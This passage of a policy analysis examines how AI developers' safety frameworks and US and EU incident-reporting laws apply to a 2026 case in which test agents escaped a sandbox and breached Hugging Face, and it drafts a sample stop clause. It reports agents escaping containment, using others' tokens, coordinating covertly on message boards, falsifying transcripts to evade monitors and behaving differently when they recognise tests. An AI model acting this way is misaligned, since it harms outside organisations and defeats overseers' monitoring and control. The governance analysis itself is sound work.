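xAI had the most unusual provision, a numerical limit on a propensity. Under its *Risk Management Framework* of August 2025, xAI would deploy a model only if its dishonesty rate was below one in two on MASK, a benchmark that tests whether a model under pressure will contradict what it otherwise gives as true. xAI listed this limit under loss of control, on the reasoning that people can control an honest model more easily. It is uncertain whether xAI still used the figure in late 2026.

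A fixed number has the advantage that an outsider can check it by running the benchmark, without interpreting words such as "hardened" or "novel". But this limit is lenient, since a model that lied in 49% of cases would pass. MASK is also the wrong test for a breach, because it measures what a model states in answer to a prompt, and an agent could answer honestly and still break into a company to complete a task. The July agents did try to deceive the scorer, but that would not have affected their results on MASK.

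xAI's framework also had a provision about events. If xAI learned of an imminent and significantly harmful event, including loss of control, it might notify the authorities or temporarily shut down the system involved. These were options and not duties, and a breach with limited damage might not have qualified. Still, xAI had at least written down that an event could be a reason to switch a model off.

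Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* of 2025 covered cybersecurity and chemical and biological weapons but had no threshold for loss of control. Meta may have added one in a later version. The company did take part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which assessed misalignment risks from agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. A company can therefore have outsiders examine this risk before its own framework requires it.

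One of Meta's cybersecurity scenarios, an attack automated from start to finish on a company-sized network that follows security best practice, is close to the Hugging Face attack. Meta had to stop development if a model would uniquely enable such a scenario and Meta could not reduce the risk. That is a stricter response than any a breach would trigger at Anthropic or Google DeepMind. But it is doubtful that Hugging Face's defences followed best practice throughout, so people would have disputed whether the scenario applied, much as they did over "hardened" targets in OpenAI's framework.

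Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* of 2025 tracked "advanced autonomy", which covers completing expert-level tasks without human help, including AI research. The agents' attack was plausibly expert-level work, so the breach would at least have justified a closer assessment. Unlike OpenAI, Microsoft attached consequences to autonomy, promising to pause development and deployment if it found a risk that it could not sufficiently reduce.

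Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework* of 2025 had thresholds for weapons, offensive cyber operations and automated AI research. A model would reach the cyber threshold if it helped a moderately skilled person find and exploit valuable new flaws. IM1 might well have reached it, although no person was using the model to attack Hugging Face. Amazon promised not to deploy such a model without suitable safeguards, but this does little about a model that the company is only testing.

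### The breach under each framework

The table shows how each provision would apply to a breach like the one in July, involving a model like IM1. Entries for the last four developers refer to their 2025 texts.

| Developer | Provision | What it measures | Likely result for this breach | Required response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings | Capability, access and how heavily people rely on the system | Borderline | A public risk assessment if the model is in scope, with no automatic halt |
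| Anthropic | Automated research | Capability and the observed pace of AI progress | Not affected | None |
| Google DeepMind | Stealth and Situational Awareness | Capability, with propensity and past events considered afterwards | Probably reached | Periodic risk assessments, and more safeguards if the risk is unacceptable |
| Google DeepMind | Cyber uplift | Capability to help attackers | Possibly reached | Protection of the weights, and safeguards against misuse before release |
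| xAI | Dishonesty rate below one in two | Propensity | Not affected | None, though xAI could choose to shut the system down |
| Meta | Automated attack on a well-protected company network | Capability | Disputed | A halt to development if Meta could not reduce the risk |
| Microsoft | Advanced autonomy | Capability | Possibly reached | Safeguards, or a pause if they are not sufficient |
| Amazon | Offensive cyber operations | Capability to help attackers | Possibly reached | Safeguards before deployment |

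## Checking the incident rules that apply whether or not a threshold is crossed

An incident rule applies because something happened, so nobody has to assess the model's capabilities first. It usually requires an investigation or a report, and seldom a halt. But these rules cover only certain events, which lawmakers have mostly defined in terms of injury, very large losses or deception. A California official said the Hugging Face breach fell outside the state's rule, though the European rule probably covered it.

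### OpenAI's own incident plan

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* summarises the company's AI Safety Incident Response Plan. Staff may learn of a possible incident from automated monitoring, a colleague, a user's complaint, a regulator or the press. They decide whether it counts as an AI safety incident, rate its severity and notify the right teams. A response team then contains the incident if necessary and establishes its root cause, scope and impact. Finally, staff work out whether any law requires a report and whether they should contact anyone else outside the company.

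OpenAI describes the plan as broader than the legal definitions, because staff use it to make operational decisions. The summary does not include the plan's definitions, its severity levels, or any deadlines other than legal ones. It also doesn't specify when staff must stop the work that led to an incident.

Classifying incidents seems to have been the weak point in July, when misbehaviour by agents did not fit OpenAI's existing categories. The company has a separate plan for cybersecurity incidents, and an agent that hacks out of a sandbox could fall under either plan.

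These provisions have some legal force because California requires large developers to follow their published frameworks, which must cover how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents. OpenAI could therefore break the law by ignoring its own procedure, even if it had no duty to report the incident. A violation would be hard to prove, because the summary commits the company to having a procedure but includes little about what the procedure must achieve.

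### California's definition

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) covers models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, whether or not the developer has released them. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the text, lists four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their alteration or removal, that results in death or bodily injury;
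- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit this behaviour and in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

The act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of several things, such as evading its developer's control or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. OpenAI's definition of loss of control repeats most of this part of the act but omits the cyberattack, so the breach fits the act's description of dangerous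 conduct better than OpenAI's.

A developer must report a critical safety incident to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for each violation by a large developer.

The breach injured no one and caused far less than $1 billion in damage, so only the fourth kind of incident could apply. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, examined the conditions for it in July and concluded that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report. They were working from OpenAI's first short statement, and some of what they did not know has since become public.

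#### Deception

In July it was unclear whether the agents had tried to hide anything, but the later investigation found that they had falsified records and disguised some commands in their transcripts. Staff and automated monitors rely on those transcripts, so falsifying them can subvert monitoring even if, as OpenAI could argue, the agents were trying to fool a performance scorer and not a safety control. The agents' escape from the sandbox is weaker evidence on this condition, because exploiting a software flaw does not necessarily deceive anyone.

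#### The exception for tests

The act excludes only evaluations designed to elicit "this behavior", meaning deception that subverts the developer's controls. The exception would apply to a test like the one in which OpenAI told Astra to give bad answers and avoid detection. OpenAI designed its July tests to elicit hacking of specified software, so Arnold and Llerena think the exception arguably does not apply to those tests. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* described the exception more broadly, reporting that the act "expressly excludes" the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

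#### Increased catastrophic risk

This is the hardest condition to satisfy. Arnold and Llerena note that almost any improvement in a model's abilities raises the risk somewhat, and that an incident with no injuries and limited financial harm falls far short of mass casualties. But the act lists an unsupervised cyberattack as one of the routes to catastrophe, and the agents carried one out against a real company.

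The act does not specify a baseline for the increase. The breach probably did demonstrate a materially higher risk than OpenAI had believed its models posed in June. If a developer has to show that 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage became materially more likely, it is doubtful whether the breach would be enough.

Arnold and Llerena also object to the structure of the definition. Regulators want reports so that they can find out whether a model deceived its developer and whether it has become more dangerous, but under the act, a developer has to answer those questions before it knows whether it must report.

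### What California decided

The nearest thing to a regulator's finding is the testimony that Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, gave to a state legislative committee on 10 August. He said the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local. The office later told the news site that the act was not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable.

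Snow's statement deserves some weight, since his office receives the reports. But he spoke before the outside investigators published their evidence of falsified records, and Mission Local's account does not include his reasoning on each condition. His office also does not enforce the act, since only the Attorney General can sue. Attorney General Rob Bonta has announced an investigation into the hack but does not appear to have published a conclusion.

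On the evidence now available, OpenAI had a reasonable argument for not reporting the incident, though a cautious company would have reported it anyway. The form requires only the date, a short description, why the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use of a model. If OpenAI discovered the incident on 20 July, when it connected its agents to Hugging Face, the deadline would have been 4 August.

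The public would have learned very little from a report. Incident reports are exempt from California's public records law, and the state's annual summaries, which begin in 2027, will be anonymised. The Office of Emergency Services also accepts reports from the public through the portal described in Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, so Hugging Face could have filed one. The office must review reports from developers but can choose whether to review those from the public.

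The act also requires reports that do not depend on an incident. Large developers must send the state a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. These summaries could cover a model like IM1. However, Arnold and Llerena warn that a company has a reason to assess less when a reporting duty depends on a risk assessment and the law sets no minimum standard for one.

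In August, OpenAI asked California to widen the law. Its proposal, described in The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, would require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for potential serious incidents, including conduct that could bypass another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information. The Hugging Face breach easily fits that description, and no one would have to prove deception or a higher risk of catastrophe. The legislature was in the last days of its session, and it was unclear whether the change could pass in time.

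#### New York and Illinois

New York's law was not in force in July and still is not. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The law's definition of a critical safety incident is the same as California's, so the same arguments would arise.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* gives a developer a much shorter deadline of 72 hours to report an incident, starting when it determines that one has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe so. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will also be able to consider further reporting requirements, which may let it fix gaps without a new law.

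The difference between a 15-day and a 72-hour reporting deadline could have mattered in July. OpenAI's responders found on 5 July that agents had taken over Artifactory. If that had counted as a reportable incident, a 72-hour deadline would have expired on 8 July, three days before the agents reached Hugging Face's servers, and a 15-day deadline on 20 July, a week after Hugging Face locked them out. A short report by 8 July might not have prevented the attack, but it would have given someone outside OpenAI a chance to ask why the company was restarting the tests.

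Illinois has a similar law. Its incident reporting duty also starts on 1 January 2027. Its framework and audit duties start in 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

### Europe's five-day deadline

The EU's AI Act requires the provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The voluntary code of practice that accompanies the act sets deadlines in days, which the act itself does not. OpenAI has signed the code in full.

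The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the code sets the deadline according to what the model's involvement led to:

| Result | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and the theft of model weights | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

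The period starts when the company knows or reasonably suspects that its model was involved. The follow-up requirements are far more extensive than California's. The company must update its report at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, then send a final report within 60 days. The final report must include a root cause analysis covering the model's outputs and any safeguards that failed.

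The Hugging Face breach fits the second row well. Agents gained administrator access at another company and took credentials and private code, which most people would call a serious breach. The row doesn't require injury or deception, and it doesn't exempt tests. Counting from 20 July, OpenAI's deadline was 25 July.

The AI Act's definition of a serious incident, reproduced in DLA Piper (2025), covers death, harm to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of fundamental rights protections, and serious harm to property or the environment, but it does not mention cybersecurity breaches. The act's definitions take precedence over the code's, so OpenAI could object that a breach counts only if it also causes one of those harms. That reading is possible but strained, because the code sets a separate deadline for breaches.

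The other objection is that IM1 was never on the market. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, the reporting duty begins only when a company places a model on the market. A recital in the act, as reproduced by DATUREX, suggests the duty could begin earlier, because it refers to incidents caused by "the development or use of the model". However, a recital helps to interpret a law and does not create a duty by itself.

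GPT-5.6 Sol's involvement may make this second objection irrelevant. OpenAI made Sol widely available on 9 July (Kahn and Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot*), two days before the attack on Hugging Face's servers. Sol accounted for only about 5% of the attacking agents and did less of the damage than the other model, but the code covers a model's direct or indirect involvement. OpenAI therefore probably had to report the breach because Sol was involved.

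#### How the Commission responded

OpenAI seems to have told the Commission promptly. An unsigned article, *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies*, quotes a Commission official who told reporters on 31 July that both companies had informed the Commission of their incidents before the public knew. If the quotation is accurate, OpenAI met the five-day deadline in substance, though the official did not say whether the company had filed a formal report.

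The Commission could not have fined OpenAI in July because its enforcement powers over these models began on 2 August. It can now impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Next Web reported that the unit that exercises these powers had 36 people at the time.

In a smaller incident in the spring, OpenAI's agents took over a disused German-language wiki and used it to pass messages to one another for two months, in about 18,000 posts. Outside researchers discovered this, and OpenAI confirmed it on 5 September. A Commission spokesperson has since confirmed that OpenAI filed an incident report, but would not say when or under which provision. The Next Web points out that the agents stole nothing and did no measurable harm, so none of the code's deadlines clearly applied.

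The code uses the term "near miss" for a serious incident that could have happened but did not. Companies' reports include data on near misses that seem connected to a serious incident, but the deadlines apply only to the incident. The European rule therefore has a gap for alarming but harmless behaviour, though the gap is much smaller than California's.

The table compares the rules as they apply to the Hugging Face breach.

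| Rule | In force in July 2026 | Main obstacle | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's incident plan | Yes | Unclear categories | Investigation required |
| California | Yes | Must show materially increased catastrophic risk | Disputed, and the state says not reportable |
| New York | No | Same as California | Disputed |
| EU code of practice | Yes, without fines until August | IM1 was not on the market | Probably reportable within five days |

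### The Medicare breach

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not learn of it until September. In *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, published in November, Information Age reported that the prime minister had called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

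Both descriptions can be right. The effects were many orders of magnitude below what OpenAI's Preparedness Framework counts as severe harm. They also show little about the model's capability, because even a fairly weak model can break into a poorly protected portal. The breach would not cross a threshold built around severe harm, which is appropriate if the threshold is meant to identify models that could cause a catastrophe.

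The owner of a health system still needs to be told that an outsider's agent has been inside it, so that staff can check what the agent read or changed and replace any passwords it saw. The size of the harm is often unknown at the start, so waiting for proof of serious harm delays the checks that would measure it.

The existing reporting rules might not have covered the breach. California's would apply only if the agent had deceived OpenAI in a way that demonstrated greater catastrophic risk, and an agent can break into someone else's system without deceiving its developer. Europe's five-day rule fits better, but OpenAI could argue that a breach with minor effects was not "serious", or that harm confined to Australia was outside the EU's concern. OpenAI's August proposal for California would probably cover the breach if the agent could have exposed confidential information, because the proposal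 does not depend on how much damage followed.

Under the incident provisions in California, New York and the EU, the report goes to a government office in that jurisdiction, not to the organisation whose systems the agent entered. California can pass a report to the US federal government, but its act doesn't require anyone to tell a foreign government. OpenAI could therefore have reported the Medicare breach to the Californian and EU authorities on time without informing the Australian government.

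All these deadlines run from when the developer discovers the incident or learns enough to suspect it, so the delay of about three months does not by itself show that OpenAI would have missed one. A company that monitors its agents poorly can comply and still report very late, which is a good argument for OpenAI's proposal to pair the reporting duty with a duty to monitor.

### Counting incidents and finding their causes

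OpenAI has since disclosed more cases of misbehaviour by its agents. The total had reached 19 by 16 October, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's October article *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*. In September, the company had promised to set out a framework for such disclosures and said it was past time for the industry to agree on standards.

The series is useful because it includes events that no law clearly required OpenAI to reveal. But OpenAI chooses which cases to publish and how to describe them, so 19 is a minimum. Calculating a rate would require knowing how many agents the company ran and how closely it monitored them. A company that monitors its agents more closely will find more incidents, and may seem worse than one that doesn't monitor them.

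METR's count covers more companies. Its *Frontier Risk Report* documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. The incidents included agents escaping from sandboxes, giving themselves more access than they were allowed, inventing results and trying to cover their tracks. The four companies that took part gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to private information. METR published the report in May, before the Hugging Face breach, so people in the industry already had good evidence that such behaviour extended beyond one company.

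The 44 incidents vary greatly in seriousness. Faking the result of a coding task and breaking out of a sandbox both count, and most of the incidents would fall well short of any legal definition. For someone judging a threshold claim, the count is evidence about the models' propensity, but it does not show that any of them had reached a dangerous level of ability.

After the breach, METR called on companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the worst ones in depth, with independent researchers leading or at least reviewing the investigations. It wants investigators to establish which models were involved, what safeguards were active, whether agents deceived people or colluded, and whether they would have gone further in other circumstances. It also wants them to look for the cause in training, for example checking whether particular training runs rewarded the behaviour,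 and to judge whether the developer's planned fixes would address it.

Investigators would need extensive access to run the models and try to reproduce the behaviour, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. In the most thorough version, the developer would retrain a model without some of its data to see whether the behaviour disappeared. METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months and suggests narrower early investigations to establish the basic facts.

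By that standard, the outside investigation of the Hugging Face breach was only a first step, because Wijk and colleagues could not run IM1 and did not examine its training. None of the reporting laws would have changed that. The European code requires a root cause analysis, but the company writes it.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

US Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July and cited the Hugging Face breach as an example of the danger. Their bill would require large developers to be able to slow, suspend or shut down their most powerful models if the Secretary of Homeland Security ordered it. As of early December 2026, Congress does not appear to have passed it.

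The bill also has a reporting list, which *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, an article from July, summarises. Developers would have to report:

- 10 or more deaths;
- $100 million in damage;
- a model's sabotage of an instruction to shut down;
- a model's concealment of its abilities or actions from monitoring;
- a loss-of-control scenario.

This is broader than California's list in most respects. The figures for deaths and damage are much lower, and, going by this summary, a developer would have to report concealment even without evidence that it had increased catastrophic risk. The Hugging Face breach could qualify as concealment, because agents falsified their records, and perhaps as loss of control.

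However, the duty applies only to events "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses. ExploitGym, the benchmark OpenAI's agents were taking, is structured testing on any ordinary reading. OpenAI would therefore probably not have had to report the breach under the bill, even though the bill's sponsors cited the breach as a reason to pass it. The draft is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the attack, which may explain the mismatch.

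An exception for testing is reasonable because testers provoke bad behaviour every day, and having to report each case would send regulators thousands of trivial reports and give companies a reason to test less. But that reason applies only to behaviour that stays inside the test. Once an agent is running commands on another company's servers, it affects people who have no part in the test, and the effect on them is the same whether or not the developer was testing.

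California's exception is safer because it depends on what the test was designed to elicit, whereas the bill's depends only on whether a test was under way. The Hugging Face breach and the break-ins by Claude and Gemini all happened during hacking tests, so the bill's exception would remove them from the reporting list.

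## Writing a threshold that an unintended breach would trigger

Lawmakers may take years to close the gap for testing, but a developer can write a better rule into its own framework now, using one of four designs. A capability threshold depends on what a model can do, a propensity threshold on how often it breaks out when it has the chance, and an event-based trigger on whether it has already broken out. Under a duty to justify, the developer may not continue training or testing a model until it has argued, with evidence, that the work is safe.

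The table estimates how each design would have worked in the months around the Hugging Face breach. It assumes that OpenAI had adopted the rule, collected the relevant evidence at the time and followed the rule, which makes the estimates favourable to all four designs.

| Design | What the developer measures | May 2026 | June 2026 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability threshold | The model's best performance | No effect, unless OpenAI tested IM1 during training | Possible trigger after the Artifactory takeover on 26 June | Trigger only after the test that led to the breach |
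| Propensity threshold | How often the model breaks out | Possible warning from rising rates of misbehaviour in training | Probable trigger | Trigger within a day of the restart |
| Event-based trigger | Whether a defined event has happened | Trigger on 13 May | Trigger on 26 or 27 June | Triggers on 5, 8 and 9 July |
| Duty to justify | Whether the evidence supports the argument for safety | Argument probably accepted until agents reached the internet on 26 May | Argument refuted | Restart on 7 July delayed until OpenAI had a new argument |

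### Capability thresholds

A capability threshold for breaches needs plainer wording than OpenAI's Critical clause, which leaves "hardened" targets and "novel" strategies undefined. A developer could write, "Using as many agents and as large a budget as the developer ever allows, the model can gain administrator access to a widely used commercial product through a flaw unknown to its maker." Two testers would usually agree on whether a model had done this. Agents met this threshold on 26 June, when they gained administrator access to Artifactory through such a flaw.

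A developer finds out what a model can do by testing it, and in July the breach happened during the test. Developers typically schedule evaluations before deployment, during training and after deployment, according to METR, so a model may first show a dangerous ability in a test that nobody has prepared for. The remedy is to run each test under the isolation and monitoring that the model would need if it turned out to have the ability being tested.

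A capability threshold also doesn't measure how a model behaves. Astra is a better hacker than Sol but left the honeypots alone, so the threshold would flag Astra even though it behaved better than Sol in that test.

A developer could lower its score by testing one agent at a time on a small reasoning budget, since OpenAI's agents were more likely to find the message board when they had larger budgets. The phrase "as many agents and as large a budget as the developer ever allows" is meant to prevent this.

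A single general score would leave less room for such choices, but the one OpenAI has suggested would probably be a poor guide to breaches. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the company's November proposal for shared limits suggested perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI calls it its "closest approximation of model IQ". OpenAI describes IM1 as comparable in scale to Sol, so the two models may have had similar perplexity, yet IM1 agents got through defences at Hugging Face that stopped a Sol agent. The difference may have come from IM1's training in persistence and collaboration, which perplexity is not designed to measure. Constantin also notes that the proposal does not specify who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

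### Propensity thresholds and rare events

A propensity threshold would set the highest acceptable rate of crossings, meaning runs in which an agent leaves its permitted environment. This follows the Federation of American Scientists' 2024 advice that developers state the likelihood and severity of the risk they accept, and quantify their thresholds as far as possible.

The rate means little without a description of the set-up. In the test that OpenAI built after the breach, the rate could fall by a factor of more than 100 when the model ran with ChatGPT's standing instructions and software. A developer could therefore pass by testing a model with its product's protections, then use it in research without them. To prevent this, the threshold should apply separately to each setting in which the developer runs the model.

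Of the four designs, this one might have given the earliest general warning, because misbehaviour increased during IM1's training. OpenAI's review found that the total rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed roughly level, but the more serious kind, such as sharing data, rose sharply. That rise would not have triggered a limit on the total. OpenAI produced these figures after the breach, using monitors it had improved with hindsight, so it might not have seen the same trend in May.

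#### What a clean test proves

The following calculations are illustrative. Suppose a developer runs one agent on each of ExploitGym's 898 tasks and sees no crossings. If the runs are independent and the true crossing rate is *p*, the chance of seeing none is (1 − *p*)<sup>898</sup>, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.33%. The developer can therefore be 95% confident only that the true rate is no higher than about 0.33%, which would still allow about 330 crossings in 100,000 runs.

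Dividing three by the number of runs without a crossing gives nearly the same answer, so a stricter limit requires more runs. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in 100,000, the developer would need about 300,000 runs without a crossing.

A low rate per agent can also add up to a high risk for the company. If each of 1,200 independent agents has a 0.1% chance of crossing, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.999<sup>1,200</sup>, or about 70%.

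#### When agents share discoveries

These calculations assume that one agent's success does not affect another's, but in July it did, because an agent that found a way out could post it for the others. Wijk and colleagues sampled 30 agents' runs at random and found that nine had received assignments that originated with a single coordinating agent.

If 1,200 agents act independently and each has a 0.1% chance of crossing, a developer should expect about one crossing, and hundreds would be practically impossible. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. When agents can communicate, the developer needs to know how likely the first crossing is and how many agents could follow, and neither can be worked out from an average rate per agent.

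A clean result is also weaker evidence when the runs are not independent. Suppose the 898 runs took place in nine batches, and one escape would have let out every agent in its batch. The developer then has only nine independent observations. Nine clean batches are compatible, at 95% confidence, with an escape in up to about 28% of batches.

#### When models recognise tests

More runs do not help if the model behaves well only because it knows it is in a test. Suppose it recognises the test in 90% of the 898 runs and behaves well in all of those. Only about 90 runs show how it acts when it does not recognise a test. The upper limit for those cases is about 3.3%, ten times the original figure. The developer rarely knows how often the model recognised the test.

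Recognising a test can also make an agent behave worse. The July agents knew they were in a test, and their reasoning about its scorer helped lead them to Hugging Face. A rate measured in tests could therefore be higher or lower than the rate in ordinary use, and the developer cannot correct it without knowing which.

Developers could also game a propensity threshold by training a model on the test until it passes. The model might learn to respect boundaries, or it might only learn what the test looks like. Keeping some tests secret from the training team would help distinguish the two.

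### Event-based triggers

An event-based trigger requires a record that something happened, but no estimate of the model's ability or usual behaviour. OpenAI uses this kind of trigger for disclosure. *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published on 16 September, sets out how the company tracks, investigates and discloses cases of misalignment. The framework is voluntary, and OpenAI released it with six reports on behaviour from the previous six months.

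A rule against using other people's logins would have applied as early as 13 May, almost two months before agents used 14 such logins to begin the attack. On that day, according to OpenAI's technical report, an agent in a training run used a Hugging Face user's exposed token to search for a missing file. The agent had permission to use the internet, but no one had given it the token.

The trigger would have made the clearest difference on 27 June, when staff traced an alert to its source. OpenAI already had the monitoring it needed to act on the alert, but it lacked a rule requiring it to stop the run.

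#### The September escape

After the breach, OpenAI built a system that was supposed to stop training automatically if a model got out. The system failed on 20 September. OpenAI had asked a research model in training to identify who wrote a blog post. When its search tool did not find the answer, the model looked for other ways onto the internet, found a gap in the network controls, and used it to ask a public chatbot questions.

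According to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026), monitoring flagged the escape within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed and the model kept running for another two and a half hours. Staff were at first unsure whether the run had stopped, and eventually ended it by hand. OpenAI then found that its monitors had graded some earlier attempts too low, and that one network monitor did not cover this training environment.

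OpenAI paused training for the second time in three months. The security upgrades it had made after the Hugging Face attack had proved insufficient, as Kahn (2026) noted in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*. The safeguards OpenAI described in November still include an automatic stop when a model in training reaches the internet, as 日本時事新聞 reported.

The September escape shows that a trigger needs a second way to stop the work, and that the developer has to test both ways. It also shows how a company could game the rule by leaving an environment unmonitored or giving events a low grade. Nothing suggests that OpenAI did either on purpose, but a company that monitors less saves money and has fewer events to act on. A clause can remove this advantage by banning agents from unmonitored environments.

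The more serious weakness of an event-based trigger is that it takes effect only after a breach. The early breaches in 2026 were small and left time to learn from them. Another model's first breach might be a catastrophe, so such a trigger cannot replace capability thresholds.

### A duty to justify

OpenAI's proposed safety documentation for frontier training runs is a version of this design. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) says a safety case has to show that a system is "acceptably safe to deploy in a given context". The duty would have to extend beyond deployment to cover the July breach, which happened during testing. The reference to context is still useful, because an argument that IM1 is safe in a sealed sandbox does not show that it is safe in one connected to a package store that can itself reach the internet.

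At the start of May, OpenAI could probably have made a reasonable case for its sandbox, which it had tested and validated. A careful reviewer might have asked what the store was connected to, but neither the reviewer nor OpenAI would have known about the store's flaws. After 26 May the argument was false, because agents had used the store to reach the internet.

The duty would have been most valuable on 7 July, when OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity evaluations. Staff had blocked the flaw they knew about, but the agents found another way out within a day. To justify the restart under the duty, staff would have had to explain why agents that had found one way out would not find another.

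A written argument can be persuasive but wrong, and the developer who writes it can choose favourable evidence and a friendly reviewer. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) recommended that governments support a network of third parties and consider using safety cases to check compliance with future regulation. METR's October review of Anthropic's risk report showed that outside review is useful. METR accepted the report's conclusion but rejected much of its reasoning, and a duty to justify also has to specify what happens after a review with that result.

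### Why not every crossing should stop the work

A rule that stopped training after every violation would stop it constantly. OpenAI reports that all current frontier models sometimes cheat on their tasks, mostly by finding answers on public websites or in a program's version history. It adds that developers may want a capable agent to take shortcuts, which makes it hard to draw the line between useful shortcuts and cheating. Anthropic's wider search for incidents flagged millions of transcripts for signs of internet access, but none was as serious as the four cases already known.

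Suppose a developer runs 100,000 agents a day and 1% of them break a minor rule. Staff receive 1,000 alerts a day. If each takes 30 minutes to check, that is 500 hours of work a day, enough to occupy more than 60 people full-time. If only one alert in 1,000 is serious, staff will come to expect the next one to be harmless. No published account shows that this kind of fatigue influenced the decision on 27 June, but a badly designed trigger would make such decisions more likely.

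Severity grades reduce the problem by reserving a stop for serious events. In August OpenAI said it was developing grades for attempts to get past a boundary, unauthorised coordination between agents, and attacks on other organisations' security controls. During training, it planned to respond by containing the behaviour immediately, correcting it during the run, or correcting it before the next run.

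The September misgrading suggests that the grades should depend on facts a monitor can establish quickly. An agent's actions are usually clearer than its intentions or the amount of damage it caused. The grades in this table, which are part of the sample clause below, use only the agent's actions.

| Grade | What the agent did | Example from 2026 | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Broke a rule of its task without getting past a security control | Looking up answers on a public website | Record it, and review the rate every week |
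| 2 | Got past a control meant to confine it, or exchanged messages with agents it was supposed to be isolated from | The first message board in May | Stop the run unless staff can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false |
| 3 | Entered someone else's system or account without permission, took administrator control of a system that other work depends on, or disabled monitoring | The takeover of Artifactory on 26 June | Stop the whole group automatically |

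### A sample clause

In this draft, an event-based trigger stops the work, and a duty to justify governs when it may resume. The 30-minute limit comes from OpenAI's current practice and the 72-hour limit from New York's law. The other figures are illustrative, and a developer would need to adjust them.

1. Event: This clause applies when an agent does anything listed in the table of grades without an instruction from an authorised person. The agent's intentions, the skill involved and the amount of damage do not affect the grade. A failed attempt counts one grade lower than a success, but never below Grade 1.
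2. Unit: The developer treats all agents running the same model in the same environment as one group, and adds any agents that have shared logins, files or messages with them. An event caused by one agent counts as an event for the group.
3. Testing: The clause covers training, evaluation, research and released products. An action in a test is exempt only if the written test plan named the target and the target's owner agreed.
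4. Decisions: Monitoring software sets the first grade. Only a safety officer who does not work on the project may lower it, and must record the reason. Any responder on duty may stop a run without asking for approval.
5. Deadlines: Staff have 30 minutes to show that a Grade 2 alarm is false. After a Grade 3 alert, the developer informs the owner of any affected system within 24 hours and the relevant authority within 72 hours. Within 60 days it publishes the model's capability level, or explains why it cannot determine one.
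6. Automatic response: At Grade 3, software stops every agent in the group and cancels their logins. If any agent is still running after five minutes, a separate system cuts off its computers. The developer tests both systems every month and runs no agents in environments that its monitors do not cover.
7. Resuming: Work stays stopped until the developer has found and closed the route, and testers from outside the project have looked for others. A reviewer must also accept a written argument that the safeguards would contain an agent that found another flaw. After a Grade 3 event, this reviewer must come from outside the company.

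The unit in item 2 avoids the dispute over whether "a model" or hundreds of agents carried out July's attack. The last deadline in item 5 connects a breach to the capability thresholds. The developer would have to decide whether the model is Critical, even though the breach alone would not prove that it is. OpenAI left that question open for IM1.

### Applying the clause to real and imagined cases

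#### The Hugging Face breach

If OpenAI had noticed the agent using a stranger's token on 13 May, that would have been a Grade 3 event. OpenAI would have had to stop the group and tell Hugging Face the next day. Agents were also adding notes to the first message board on 13 May, so an investigation might have found that too.

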